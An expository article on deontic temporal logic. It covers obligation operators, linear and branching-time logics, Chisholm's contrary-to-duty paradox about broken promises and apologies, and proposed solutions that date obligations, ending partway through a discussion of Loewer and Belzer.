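# Deontic temporal logic: promises, deadlines and the duties that follow a violation

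## Obligation and time: the two kinds of logic

Deontic temporal logic is a family of formal systems for reasoning about what agents ought to do or may do at particular times. A tenant owes rent by the first of the month, and a library member who keeps a book too long owes a fine from the day after the due date. Duties like these begin, persist and fall due, and people sometimes break them. The field joins two older subjects. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, took its modern form in Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951. Temporal logic, the logic of what was, is and will be the case, goes back to Arthur Prior in the same decade. Richard Montague and Brian Chellas built some of the first systems that combined them, in 1968 and 1969, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*.

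Deontic temporal logic combines standard deontic logic, which distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable states of affairs but does not represent time, with temporal logic, which represents time but has no notion of better or worse.

### Obligation without a clock

Standard deontic logic, also known as KD, adds a single operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. O p means "it is obligatory that p", where p is any statement, such as "you pay the rent". The symbols ¬, → and ∧ mean "not", "if … then" and "and". O is also enough to define prohibition and permission. Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory (O ¬p), and permitted when it is not forbidden, so P p is short for ¬O ¬p. Logicians call O and P duals, and the same relation holds between "necessary" and "possible" and between "all" and "some". Permission in this sense is thin, because it requires only that there be no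 contrary obligation.

O is defined in terms of possible worlds. Relative to any given world, the acceptable, or ideal, worlds are those where everything obligatory in the given world happens. O p is true when p holds in every acceptable world, and P p is true when p holds in at least one. If you owe rent, you pay it in all the acceptable worlds. In some of them you pay by bank transfer and in others in cash, so both methods are permitted and neither is obligatory.

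In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the system rests on two axioms about O and one rule. Axiom K lets obligation pass along an obligatory conditional: from O(p → q) and O p, infer O q. The rule makes every logical truth obligatory, which sounds odd and is mostly a technical convenience. Axiom D is the one that matters most for what follows:

O p → ¬O ¬p

Under D, nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. In terms of worlds, D requires that every world have at least one acceptable world. If O p and O ¬p were both true, p and ¬p would both hold in that acceptable world, which is impossible.

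Axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations, is open to doubt, since people do promise the same evening to two different friends. But deleting only D makes things worse, because the remaining principles then yield O r for any r, given O p and O ¬p, since a contradiction implies everything. Someone who made both promises would be obliged to do everything, including commit crimes.

Another familiar principle about necessity is that whatever is necessary is true. The system has to omit the counterpart for obligation, O p → p, because people violate their obligations. O p and ¬p can both be true, in which case the actual world is not one of the acceptable worlds.

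An obligation can be violated without producing an inconsistency, and Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, treats this as the central difference between obligations and other restrictions on behaviour. If an engineer says that a car with a built-in speed limiter never exceeds 100, and the car then does 120, the statement was false. But when a driver does 120 past a sign that sets a limit of 100, the limit still applies to her, which is why she gets a fine. A logic of norms therefore has to describe both the rule and the breach without contradiction, especially since some duties, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after a breach.

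### Time as a line

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for checking the behaviour of computer programs. LTL describes single runs, where a run is an endless sequence of states, one for each discrete time step. LTL has four main operators.

| Formula | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p holds at the next step | X receipt: a receipt arrives at the next step |
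| F p ("eventually") | p holds now or at some later step | F pay: you pay sooner or later |
| G p ("always") | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬smoke: nobody smokes, now or ever |
| p U q ("until") | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | locked U pay: the gate stays locked until you pay |

The operators can be nested, so G(invoice → F pay) means that a payment eventually follows every invoice. Like O and P, G and F are duals, so "always p" is the same as "not eventually not-p". It is safer to write prohibition as O ¬p, because some deontic logicians use F for "forbidden" and here F already means "eventually".

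The table follows the normal convention in computer science and counts the present step as part of the future. Philosophers normally exclude it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives both versions. F sets no time limit, so a debtor who pays after forty years has still made F pay true. A deadline therefore needs something more than "eventually".

### Time as a tree

A single run cannot represent the fact that you could have paid but didn't. That requires a structure with several possible futures. In 1958 Saul Kripke suggested in a letter to Prior that time be pictured as a tree, and Prior developed the idea through the 1960s. The points of the tree are moments. Branches fork only towards the future, so each moment has one past and possibly many futures. A history is one complete path through the tree.

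For example, the trunk could be a moment on Monday when you owe a payment due by Friday. Two branches leave it. On the left branch you pay on Wednesday, and nothing after that matters. On the right branch Wednesday passes without a payment, and the branch forks again. You either pay on Friday or end Friday with the debt unpaid. This gives three histories, which we can call *early*, *last-minute* and *default*. All three share Monday, and *last-minute* and *default* also share the unpaid Wednesday.

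A statement about the future is true or false only relative to a moment and a history. On Monday, "you pay by Friday" is true relative to *early* and false relative to *default*. A statement is settled at a moment if it is true there on every history still open. On Monday, neither "you pay by Friday" nor its negation is settled. If you pay on Wednesday, it is then settled that you pay by Friday. If you have not paid on Wednesday, the matter is still open, and if Friday ends without a payment, it is settled that you did not pay by Friday.

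So a claim can be true without being settled. Relative to *default*, it is already true on Monday that you will not pay, although you still can. Philosophers disagree about whether one of the open histories is *the* actual future, but settledness does not depend on the answer. *Branching Time* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the competing accounts at length.

Computation tree logic, or CTL, which Allen Emerson and Edmund Clarke introduced in 1982, builds this quantification over futures into the temporal operators. Each of them comes with a prefix, A for "on all histories from here" or E for "on some history from here":

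- AX p: whatever happens, p holds at the next step. AX receipt means that a receipt is bound to arrive next.
- EF p: on some future, p eventually holds. EF pay means that you can still end up paying.
- AG p: on every future, p always holds. AG ¬smoke means that nobody can ever smoke here.
- A(p U q): on every future, p holds until q does. A(locked U pay) means that you are bound to pay, and that the gate stays locked until you do.

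If *default* runs on for ever without a payment, then on the unpaid Wednesday EF pay is true and AF pay is false. CTL formulas are true or false at a moment, without reference to a particular history. This keeps automatic checking efficient, since the work grows linearly with the size of the formula and of the model. But it also limits what CTL can express. For example, CTL cannot express "On some history, you pay again and again for ever", because that would put F directly inside G with no prefix between them. Neither LTL nor CTL contains the other, but a richer logic called CTL* contains both.

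The letter A is easy to misread in a discussion of norms because it ranges over all possible futures, both good and bad. AF pay means that payment is inevitable, which is a much stronger claim than that payment is due, and a different kind of claim.

### A proposition for wrongdoing

There is a way to get obligation into a temporal logic without a new operator. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger, working independently, each found that necessity plus one special proposition is enough. In Anderson's version the proposition, written here as Viol, is true where someone has broken a norm. With □ for "necessarily", the definition reads:

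O p = □(¬p → Viol)

An act is obligatory when not doing it necessarily means a violation. Anderson also needed to assume that violation is not itself necessary (¬□Viol). Axiom D, which rules out p and ¬p both being obligatory, then follows. If both were obligatory, either one would bring a violation, and since one of them must be the case, violation would be unavoidable. "Ought implies can" follows similarly. If p is impossible, ¬p is certain, so an obligation to bring about p would again make violation unavoidable.

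The reduction looks circular as a philosophical analysis of obligation, because "someone has broken a norm" already contains the idea of a norm. Anderson at first read the constant as liability to a sanction, which avoids the circle but faces the objection that some duties carry no sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly notes that the reduction's formal usefulness doesn't depend on the philosophical question.

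In a tree of histories, the natural reading of □ is "it is settled that". Paul Bartha used this reading in 1993 in a logic of agency in which an agent is obliged to do something if it is settled that there is wrongdoing unless she does it. Viol is then an ordinary proposition, true at some moments and false at others, so the temporal operators apply to it directly. For example, G ¬Viol describes a run in which nobody ever breaks a norm.

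But someone has to decide when Viol is true, which Anderson never had to do. In the payment example, the violation occurs when Friday ends, so Monday's obligation is better written as "it is settled that if you don't pay by Friday, then *eventually* Viol". Viol also shouldn't stay true permanently after the first breach, because violation would then be settled, the assumption ¬□Viol would fail, and by the definition everything would be obligatory. A workable system ties Viol to the moment of the breach or uses a separate constant for each norm.

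### When a duty holds and what it is about

The sentence "today you are obliged to pay by Friday" contains two times. "Today" is when the obligation is in force, and in a formula it stands outside the obligation operator O. "By Friday" is part of what you are obliged to do, so it stands inside O. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about a promise, in which it is true on Monday that you ought to keep your promise on Friday.

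"On Friday you are obliged to pay" could mean that the duty starts on Friday, or that you already have a duty to pay on Friday. The order of the operators O (obligation) and X (next step) distinguishes these readings. X O p means that at the next step there will be an obligation that p, as with a law that takes effect tomorrow. O X p means that there is an obligation now that p hold at the next step. An obligation of the second kind can affect what you should do today. For example, someone who must be at the airport tomorrow morning should not leave for a remote island tonight.

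An obligation can also stop being in force before the time it refers to arrives. If you owe a debt due on Friday and your creditor forgives it on Wednesday, you are obliged on Monday to pay by Friday, but on Thursday you no longer are. It is harder to say what happens to the duty when Friday passes without payment, and logics of deadlines differ on this.

The time when an obligation is in force can differ from the time when it is to be fulfilled, and the difference matters because axiom D applies to obligations in force at the same moment. Suppose your employer tells you on Monday to be in Paris on Friday, then on Wednesday withdraws that instruction and tells you to stay in London on Friday. You couldn't follow both instructions, but the obligations don't conflict because they were never in force together. If both had been in force on Wednesday, D would rule the situation out.

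### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is in some *state* at each step, for instance a position on a grid, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and returns a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Later rewards count for less, because each is multiplied by a *discount* factor γ, usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now. The sequence of states the agent passes through is a run in the LTL sense, so a temporal formula can be true or false of its behaviour. The reward, however, is a single number and doesn't show whether an action is forbidden or only undesirable.

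## Chisholm's puzzle about duties that follow a violation

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences about a man, whom later writers call Jones, and his neighbours:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He doesn't go.

The situation is ordinary. Jones is letting his neighbours down, and making them wait for help that never arrives would be worse. All four sentences can be true together, and none follows from the others. But every translation into standard deontic logic either contains a contradiction or makes at least one sentence follow from the others.

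The third sentence expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that takes effect when someone violates the primary obligation, here the obligation to go and help. The pattern also occurs in legislation. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) mentions an example in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The paper describes a course that uses Chisholm's puzzle to lead students beyond standard deontic logic.

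A later version, adapted from work by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, is about a promise. On Monday you promise a friend that you will help her on Friday. You also see her every Saturday. Now suppose that:

- You ought to keep your promise.
- It ought to be that, if you keep it, you don't apologise on Saturday.
- If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise on Saturday.
- You don't keep it.

In this version the secondary duty clearly comes after the violation, whereas Jones would presumably phone his neighbours before setting out.

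### Deriving the contradiction

Let k stand for "you keep your promise" and a for "you apologise". The most literal translation puts O where the English sentence has "ought". In the second sentence "ought" comes before the "if", so O governs the whole conditional, while in the third it comes after the "if" clause, so O governs only the apology. The first four lines below translate the four sentences, and the remaining lines follow from them.

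| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O k | you ought to keep your promise |
| 2 | O(k → ¬a) | it ought to be that, if you keep it, you don't apologise |
| 3 | ¬k → O a | if you don't keep it, you ought to apologise |
| 4 | ¬k | you don't keep it |
| 5 | O ¬a | from 1 and 2, by axiom K |
| 6 | O a | from 3 and 4, by ordinary propositional logic |
| 7 | ¬O ¬a | from 6, by axiom D |

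Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other.

The steps to lines 5 and 6 use two common kinds of inference. The step to line 5 is deontic detachment, which combines a conditional obligation with an obligation to fulfil its condition. If you ought to visit your aunt, and ought to bring a cake if you visit, then you ought to bring a cake. The step to line 6 is factual detachment, which combines a conditional obligation with the fact that its condition is true, whether or not it ought to be. If your library book is late, and you ought to pay a fine if it is late, then you ought to pay a fine.

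The position of O determines which kind of detachment a conditional allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out that O(p → q) allows deontic but not factual detachment, while p → O q allows the reverse. The literal translation uses one formula of each kind, so it allows both inferences.

### Moving the operator

An obvious reply is to move O in one or both conditionals. Each conditional has two possible positions for O, so there are four possible translations. O k and ¬k are the same in all of them.

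| "If you keep it, no apology" | "If you don't, an apology" | Result | Duty about apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(k → ¬a) | ¬k → O a | contradiction | both to apologise and not to |
| k → O ¬a | ¬k → O a | the first conditional follows from ¬k | to apologise |
| O(k → ¬a) | O(¬k → a) | the second conditional follows from O k | not to apologise |
| k → O ¬a | O(¬k → a) | both conditionals follow | none |

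The last three are consistent, but they achieve this by using a conditional with almost no content. The symbol → is the material conditional, which is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. Once you have broken your promise, k is false, so k → O ¬a is automatically true. For the same reason, "if you keep your promise, you ought to burn your friend's house down" is also true.

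The formula O(¬k → a) has a similar defect. Given O k, you keep your promise in every acceptable world, so ¬k → a is automatically true in all of them. So is ¬k → s, where s is "you steal her car". A duty to keep your promise would therefore imply a duty to steal her car if you break the promise.

Arthur Prior noticed this in 1954, nine years before Chisholm's article. Von Wright's original system used O(p → q) for conditional obligations. Hansen recounts in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that von Wright took Prior's objection seriously enough to withdraw that formula and introduce a new operator with the condition built in.

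Prior's result looks harmless on Anderson's definition of O, where O p means that ¬p necessarily leads to a violation. Breaking your promise is already a violation, so breaking it without apologising is a violation too, and so is breaking it without stealing a car. But as Hansen notes, we normally think that someone who does wrong and then fails to make amends has committed an *additional* wrong. O(¬k → a) doesn't express this, because it is true whether or not failing to apologise is an additional wrong.

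### The pragmatic oddity

The second translation in the table, with O inside both conditionals, at least delivers the right verdict about Saturday, which is that you ought to apologise. It has another problem:

1. O k, because you ought to keep your promise.
2. O a, by factual detachment, because you didn't keep it.
3. O(k ∧ a), because in standard deontic logic two obligations always combine into one.

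It follows that you ought to keep your promise and also apologise for not keeping it. In every acceptable world, then, you help your friend on Friday and apologise to her on Saturday for not helping.

Prakken and Sergot called this the pragmatic oddity. The two obligations are consistent, since a person could help and then apologize anyway, but nobody would infer them both from the four sentences. The derivation doesn't use axiom D, so it also works in weaker systems that allow conflicting obligations. The literal translation yields the oddity in addition to its contradiction.

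### Nine conditions for a solution

In 2002 the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones listed what they thought an adequate treatment must achieve. Applied to the promise, their conditions are:

1. The four formulas are consistent.
2. None of them follows from the others.
3. The method also works for examples that don't seem to involve time or action, such as a rule about dogs and warning signs.
4. The two conditional sentences have the same logical form.
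5. It is possible to derive what you actually ought to do, given that you break your promise: apologise.
6. It is possible to derive what ideally ought to happen: you keep your promise and don't apologise.
7. It is possible to express the fact that you have violated an obligation.
8. The pragmatic oddity doesn't follow.
9. The translation of each sentence doesn't depend on how the others are translated.

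Standard deontic logic easily meets the seventh condition, since O k ∧ ¬k describes a violation, but it has trouble with most of the others. The last condition is easy to overlook. It rules out fitting the translation to the answer by choosing a position for O only because the other position would contradict the next sentence.

Not everyone accepts the whole list. The fourth condition requires two conditionals to have the same form, but the English sentences seem to differ in form. Rönnedal (2019), in *Contrary-to-Duty Paradoxes and Counterfactual Deontic Logic*, counts it as a merit when a translation preserves this difference. He also thinks a solution should handle chains of violations, which the list doesn't mention. For example, if you break your promise on Friday and then don't apologise on Saturday, you ought to apologise on Sunday.

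Rönnedal doubts that any solution can satisfy every condition that philosophers have proposed. Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, go further, claiming that the paradox has no single solution, because it combines several separate problems about how "ought" works. The conditions are still useful for comparing proposals, but counting how many each proposal meets is not enough, because failing the first rules a proposal out, while failing the fourth may be justified.

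### Dropping an axiom or an intuition

The contradiction depends on axiom D, so one reply is to drop D. Some philosophers want to drop it anyway, because they think there are genuine moral dilemmas. Without D, "you ought to apologise" and "you ought not to apologise" can both be true.

But this misdescribes your situation. You let a friend down and should now apologize, which isn't a dilemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a solution shouldn't produce a dilemma here even if dilemmas exist elsewhere. A single conflict would also make everything obligatory, as with the two promises for the same evening. And dropping D would leave the pragmatic oddity in place, since the oddity doesn't depend on D.

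Another reply is that our intuitions are wrong, and the four sentences are in fact inconsistent or redundant. An inconsistent translation would then be accurate. But the only support for this seems to be the difficulty of finding a better translation. People say things like "you should have come, but since you didn't, you should apologise", and their listeners know what to do. Some other set of contrary-to-duty sentences may well be inconsistent, but that wouldn't show that these four are. Rönnedal takes the reply seriously for cases where all the duties hold at the same moment, but he doesn't extend it to the promise.

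### Keeping only one kind of detachment

The more common response is to give up one of the two inferences. Willer, in *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts*, describes this as the received lesson of the puzzle. It is easiest to state with a formula for conditional obligation that leaves open how the "if" works. Let O(q/p) mean "given p, it ought to be that q". Then:

- Factual detachment: from O(q/p) and p, infer O q.
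- Deontic detachment: from O(q/p) and O p, infer O q.

If both are valid without restriction, you ought to apologise and ought not to, whatever the details of O(q/p).

One group of logicians keeps deontic detachment. They treat O(q/p) as a single operator that can't be broken down into an "if" and an "ought", much as the probability of q given p isn't the probability of a conditional. In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed interpreting this operator by ranking possible worlds from better to worse. O(q/p) is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds, and O q is true when q holds in the best worlds overall.

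The promise example then becomes O k, O(¬a/k), O(a/¬k) and ¬k. In the best worlds you keep your promise and don't apologise, so O ¬a follows. In the best of the worlds where you break your promise, you apologise, but none of these is among the best worlds overall, so O a does not follow. There is therefore no contradiction, and the four formulas are independent of each other.

This keeps the wrong obligation. You have broken your promise, yet the only unconditional obligation the logic gives you for Saturday is not to apologise. Likewise, in Chisholm's example, Jones stays at home and yet ought to tell his neighbours that he is on his way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what the point of a conditional obligation is if its condition can come true without anything following. Logicians in this group therefore often allow factual detachment when p is settled, meaning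 that it is too late for p to be false. Solutions that attach dates to obligations start from that restriction.

Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, argues that even this can miss a duty that remains after it can no longer be fulfilled. Suppose Jones is out of town and his neighbours need help. If he can still catch a train tonight, he ought to go and tell them he is coming. If bad weather has stopped all the trains, he ought not to tell them he is coming, and it no longer makes sense to advise him to go. But suppose Jones is a firefighter who missed the last train. He ought not to tell them he is coming, yet he still has a duty to go and help, which he is failing to fulfil. An account that considers only the best of the worlds still open to Jones gives the right advice about what to tell the neighbours, but it loses the duty to go, because he goes in none of those worlds.

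Won's remedy is to distinguish the "ought" that states a rule from the "ought" that states a judgement about what to do in the present circumstances. The rule that firefighters must help still holds after Jones misses the train, even though nobody could sensibly tell him to follow it now. The puzzle does seem to involve both uses, since the third condition for the firefighter, that he is failing in a duty, makes no sense if he no longer has the duty.

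### A stronger "if"

The other group keeps factual detachment and blames the material conditional. That diagnosis is plausible even apart from the contradiction. If ¬k → O a expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation, then keeping a promise makes it true that, if you don't keep it, you ought to lie, steal and cheat.

Mott (1973), in *On Chisholm's paradox*, argued that standard deontic logic needs only a stronger conditional, not a special operator for conditional obligation. The usual candidate is the counterfactual, written p □→ q and read "if p were the case, q would be the case". It is true when q holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where p holds. For Mott, what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from here, which may not be a perfect one.

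With this conditional, the four sentences become:

- O k
- k □→ O ¬a
- ¬k □→ O a
- ¬k

The formulas are consistent. You didn't keep your promise, so O a follows by factual detachment. O ¬a doesn't follow, because O k means only that you ought to keep your promise, and the second formula implies nothing about your actual duties unless you do keep it. No formula is redundant either. Breaking your promise doesn't settle what your duties would have been if you had kept it. The two conditionals have the same form, and O has the same meaning throughout.

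This is much better than the earlier replies, but it still fails, or nearly fails, three of the nine conditions. The pragmatic oddity returns because O k and O a still combine into O(k ∧ a). The method also can't derive the ideal obligation not to apologise, and it has difficulty with examples that don't involve time.

One could try to recover the ideal obligation by putting O in front of the first conditional, as in the English sentence. James Tomberlin argued for a reading of this kind in 1981. But O(k □→ ¬a) and O k imply O ¬a, so the original contradiction returns. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the reply that the contradiction is itself a reason to leave O inside the conditional, but the ninth condition forbids this kind of reasoning.

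Putting O in front of both conditionals avoids the contradiction, but Rönnedal thinks that O(¬k □→ a) is then false. In an acceptable world, you help your friend and don't apologise. The most similar world in which you don't help her is presumably one where you still don't apologise, since that changes as little as possible. This argument isn't conclusive, because someone who does everything they ought to do might also be disposed to apologise if they slipped up, and that disposition could count towards similarity. But even if O(¬k □→ a) is true, it and ¬k don't together imply O a, so this formalisation doesn't give you a duty to apologise when you break your promise.

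The most serious objection is to factual detachment itself. Suppose it is true on Monday that you won't keep your promise, although you still could. Unrestricted factual detachment implies that you already ought to apologise. Judith DeCew objected in 1981 that this is too early, because as long as you can keep your promise you ought to keep it, and if you keep it there will be nothing to apologise for. *Conditional Obligation*, a 1983 Toronto dissertation, also argued against Mott's unrestricted rule.

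The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example. If Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Suppose he is going to kill her, though he could easily not do so. By factual detachment, he ought to kill her gently. But he ought not to kill her at all, and planning to kill her shouldn't give him a duty to do it gently.

In 1998 Daniel Bonevac tried a different conditional, which holds only in normal cases and gives way to contrary information. On his account factual detachment takes priority, so once you break your promise you ought to apologise, and the opposite conclusion no longer holds. But this treats a broken obligation like a cancelled one. If your friend phones on Thursday to say that she no longer needs help, nothing you do violates your promise or your duty not to apologise on Saturday. If she still needs help and you don't turn up, you have violated your promise,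 and a logic of violations has to distinguish the two cases.

Rönnedal's own version keeps the counterfactual and adds dates. On Monday you ought not to apologise on Saturday, but on Friday, once you have broken your promise, you ought to. These obligations are in force at different times, so they don't conflict, and the pragmatic oddity disappears. The ideal obligation can also be derived. By his count, the system meets every Carmo–Jones condition except the fourth and perhaps part of the third.

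Deontic temporal logic has difficulty when the secondary duty comes before the violation. Suppose you ought to phone your friend on Wednesday if you aren't going to help her on Friday. Rönnedal tries four translations of this example. The most direct one is inconsistent, and it also implies that on Monday you ought both to help on Friday and to phone on Wednesday to say that you won't. The others avoid the contradiction but have different problems. He concludes that combining temporal logic with the built-in conditional O(q/p) is more promising, although this too has difficulty when the duties are simultaneous.

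The dated counterfactual works for the promise and the apology, but not for Chisholm's original example, because Jones would naturally tell his neighbours that he is coming before he goes, or at the latest as he sets out.

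## Solving the puzzle by dating obligations

That last solution relies mainly on the dates, which resolve the puzzle even without the counterfactual. The duty not to apologise holds on Monday, and the duty to apologise holds only once the breach is settled, so the two are never in force together.

*Temporal Aspects of Obligations in Deontic Logic*, a history covering 1951 to 1981, describes how Patricia Greenspan used the time at which an "ought" holds to tackle Chisholm's puzzle. Héctor-Neri Castañeda distinguished several other times, such as the time of the required action and the time at which someone utters the ought-statement, but doubted that time could solve the puzzle. Thomason's *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (1981), first presented in December 1970, gave a formal system for obligations in time. Lennart Åqvist and J. Hoepelman published results about a "tree" system of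 deontic tense logic in the same volume. These approaches share the definition that you ought to do whatever you do in the best futures still available to you, which is close to the title of Fred Feldman's 1986 book, *Doing the Best We Can*.

### The promise on a tree

Suppose that the promise can turn out in three ways:

- *kept*: you help your friend on Friday and don't apologise on Saturday.
- *amends*: you don't help her, and you apologise.
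- *silence*: you don't help her, and you don't apologise.

All three histories share Monday. *Amends* and *silence* also share the Friday on which you fail to turn up, and separate on Saturday. *Kept* ranks best, *amends* second and *silence* worst. We define O p as true at a moment if p holds on all the best histories still open at that moment.

| Moment | Open histories | Best of these | What you ought to do about Saturday |
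|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | *kept*, *amends*, *silence* | *kept* | not apologise |
| after Friday, promise kept | *kept* | *kept* | not apologise |
| after Friday, promise broken | *amends*, *silence* | *amends* | apologise |

On Monday you also ought to keep your promise, because you do so on *kept*, the best open history. After the breach, *kept* is no longer open. You then ought to apologise, because you do so on *amends*, the best history left, though not a good one. The set of open histories has shrunk, but their ranking has not changed.

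At each moment there is at least one best open history, so you can never be obliged both to apologise and not to. The pragmatic oddity doesn't arise either. It would be obligatory that you keep your promise and apologise for breaking it only if you did both on every best open history, and you do both on none of them. Chains of violations work in the same way. Suppose Saturday passes without an apology, and *silence* forks on Sunday into a history with a late apology and one without. If the history with the late apology ranks higher, you ought to apologise on Sunday.

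The tree omits a fourth possibility, that you help your friend and apologise anyway. Without it, "if you keep your promise, you ought not to apologise" is true only because the tree offers no alternative. Rönnedal includes this case in a model with four worlds and three times. On Monday, the only acceptable world is the one where you help and don't apologise. After Friday, that world is still the acceptable one if you helped, but if you didn't, the acceptable world is the one where you apologise for not helping. After Saturday, nothing is left to decide, and each world is acceptable only relative to itself. The fourth history has to rank below *kept*. The story doesn't determine whether it is better or worse than breaking the promise, but none of the obligations in the table depends on that.

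The definition assumes that there is always a best open history, rather than an endless series of better ones. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, think that deontic logic needs this assumption. Without it, each further fact about the situation could reverse the previous verdict. One fact could favour an apology, that fact and a second could favour silence, all three could favour an apology again, and so on for ever. There could then be no answer to what you ought to do, even if all the facts were settled.

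The duty to apologise begins when the breach is settled, which may happen before Friday. If you board a three-day ferry on Thursday, you can no longer keep your promise. Deciding not to help isn't enough, since you can change your mind. José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who drew up the nine conditions for a solution, do treat such a decision as enough. In their system, when you decide not to help, you acquire an "actual" obligation to apologise, alongside an "ideal" obligation to help and not apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that you could then get rid of an obligation too easily, just by intending not to fulfil it. It also argues that two kinds of "ought" are unnecessary here, because the two obligations seem to differ only in when they are in force. This seems right for the promise, where the secondary duty comes later, but it may not hold in every case.

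### Dated conditional obligations

The tree starts from a ranking and computes obligations. Rönnedal (2018), in *Temporal Alethic Dyadic Deontic Logic and the Contrary-to-Duty Obligation Paradox*, gives a system in which the four sentences themselves can be premises. "Alethic" means that the logic includes necessity and possibility, and "dyadic" refers to the conditional operator O(q/p). The system also has an operator for dates. Write R₁ p for "p is true on Monday", R₂ p for "p is true on Friday" and R₃ p for "p is true on Saturday". With k for keeping the promise and a for apologising, the translation is:

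| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R₁ O(R₂ k) | on Monday, you ought to keep your promise on Friday |
| R₁ O(R₃ ¬a / R₂ k) | on Monday, given that you keep it on Friday, you ought not to apologise on Saturday |
| R₁ O(R₃ a / R₂ ¬k) | on Monday, given that you don't keep it on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday |
| R₂ ¬k | on Friday, you don't keep it |

The date in front of O is when the obligation is in force. An obligation without a condition, as in the first row, is short for one whose condition is a logical truth. The four formulas are consistent and independent of each other, and the two conditionals have the same form.

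The duty not to apologise follows by deontic detachment. In every world that is acceptable on Monday, you keep your promise on Friday. Given that you keep it, you ought not to apologise, so in all these worlds you don't apologise. Hence R₁ O(R₃ ¬a) holds, which means that on Monday, you ought not to apologise on Saturday.

The duty to apologise doesn't follow from the four formulas, because the third row only concerns an obligation that is in force on Monday. It has to be still in force on Friday:

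R₂ O(R₃ a / R₂ ¬k)

The Friday duty to apologise needs a separate premise because it doesn't follow from the Monday one. Suppose that on Thursday your friend quarrels with you over something else and asks you never to contact her again. It could be true on Monday that you ought to apologise if you break your promise, but false by Friday. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the English sentence may express both the Monday and the Friday formula, and adding the Friday formula keeps the set of premises consistent and free of redundancy.

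The condition must also be settled. Rönnedal's derivation uses the principle that a world can be acceptable at a time only if it is still possible at that time. Every world that is acceptable on Friday, after you have broken your promise, therefore has the same past as the actual world, including the broken promise. The conditional obligation in force on Friday requires an apology on Saturday in all of these worlds, so on Friday you ought to apologise on Saturday.

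The same argument fails for Monday. A world that is possible on Monday needs to match the actual world only up to Monday, so it can be one in which you keep your promise. Even if it is already true on Monday that you will break the promise, no duty to apologise follows yet. This answers Judith DeCew's objection that unrestricted factual detachment produces the duty to apologise too early.

On a tree, O(q/p) is true at a moment exactly when q holds on the best of the open histories where p holds. If p is settled, it holds on all the open histories, so the condition p excludes none of them and O(q/p) is equivalent to O q. Factual detachment from settled conditions therefore follows from the definition, without an additional rule.

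Dating obligations has an awkward result when the secondary duty comes before the breach, as with the duty to phone on Wednesday if you aren't going to help on Friday. On Wednesday you can still help, so the breach isn't settled and you have no duty to phone. On Friday the breach is settled, but it is too late to phone on Wednesday. The conditional obligation can therefore be true all along without ever producing a duty, even for someone who doesn't intend to turn up. A rule that requires a warning sign whenever there is a forbidden dog leaves no time gap between the breach and the secondary duty, and causes a different problem.

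### The dilemma of commitment and detachment

Job van Eck, who developed a dated logic of obligation and necessity around 1980, used it to address the dilemma of commitment and detachment, a general problem about conditional obligations. Detachment means deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. It should be possible, because we can't take a conditional obligation seriously if it can never lead to an unconditional one. But it should also not be possible, because it can derive conflicting obligations from compatible rules. Suppose you ought to do q given p, and ought not to do q given r. These two rules are compatible, and p and r may both be true. If a true condition were always enough for detachment, you would then be obliged both to do q and not to do it.

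Restricting detachment to settled conditions often avoids both horns of the dilemma. Suppose that your contract requires you to work on Friday, and that you ought to stay at home if you have a fever. You will in fact have one. On Monday the contract is settled but the fever isn't, so you ought to work on Friday. The rule about the fever still matters, because it will produce a duty to stay at home if you fall ill.

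By Friday morning, though, both conditions are settled. If both conditional obligations were still in force, you would have to work and to stay at home, which axiom D excludes. So at least one has lapsed. Presumably it is the obligation to work, but this doesn't follow from the dates or from the notion of being settled. It depends entirely on a premise about which norm is still in force, and someone who applies the logic has to supply that premise.

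### Which facts are enough

Loewer and Belzer make that burden an explicit premise. In their version of Chisholm's story, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and she ought to call ahead if she buys it. If she doesn't buy the ticket, she ought not to say that she is coming. She doesn't buy it.

Thomason had suggested that once we take time into account, we no longer need a special operator for conditional obligation. Loewer and Belzer agree that time matters but think the operator is still needed. They first try a system with dates and the material conditional. Let t be the last moment at which Arabella can still buy the ticket, and u the moment just after it. At t she ought to buy it, and ought to call if she buys it. If she doesn't buy it, then at u she ought not to call. There is no contradiction, because the duties to call and not to call have different dates.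 But the material conditional is still true whenever its antecedent is false. They also complain that the system leaves it "completely mysterious" why calling is obligatory at one moment and forbidden at the next.

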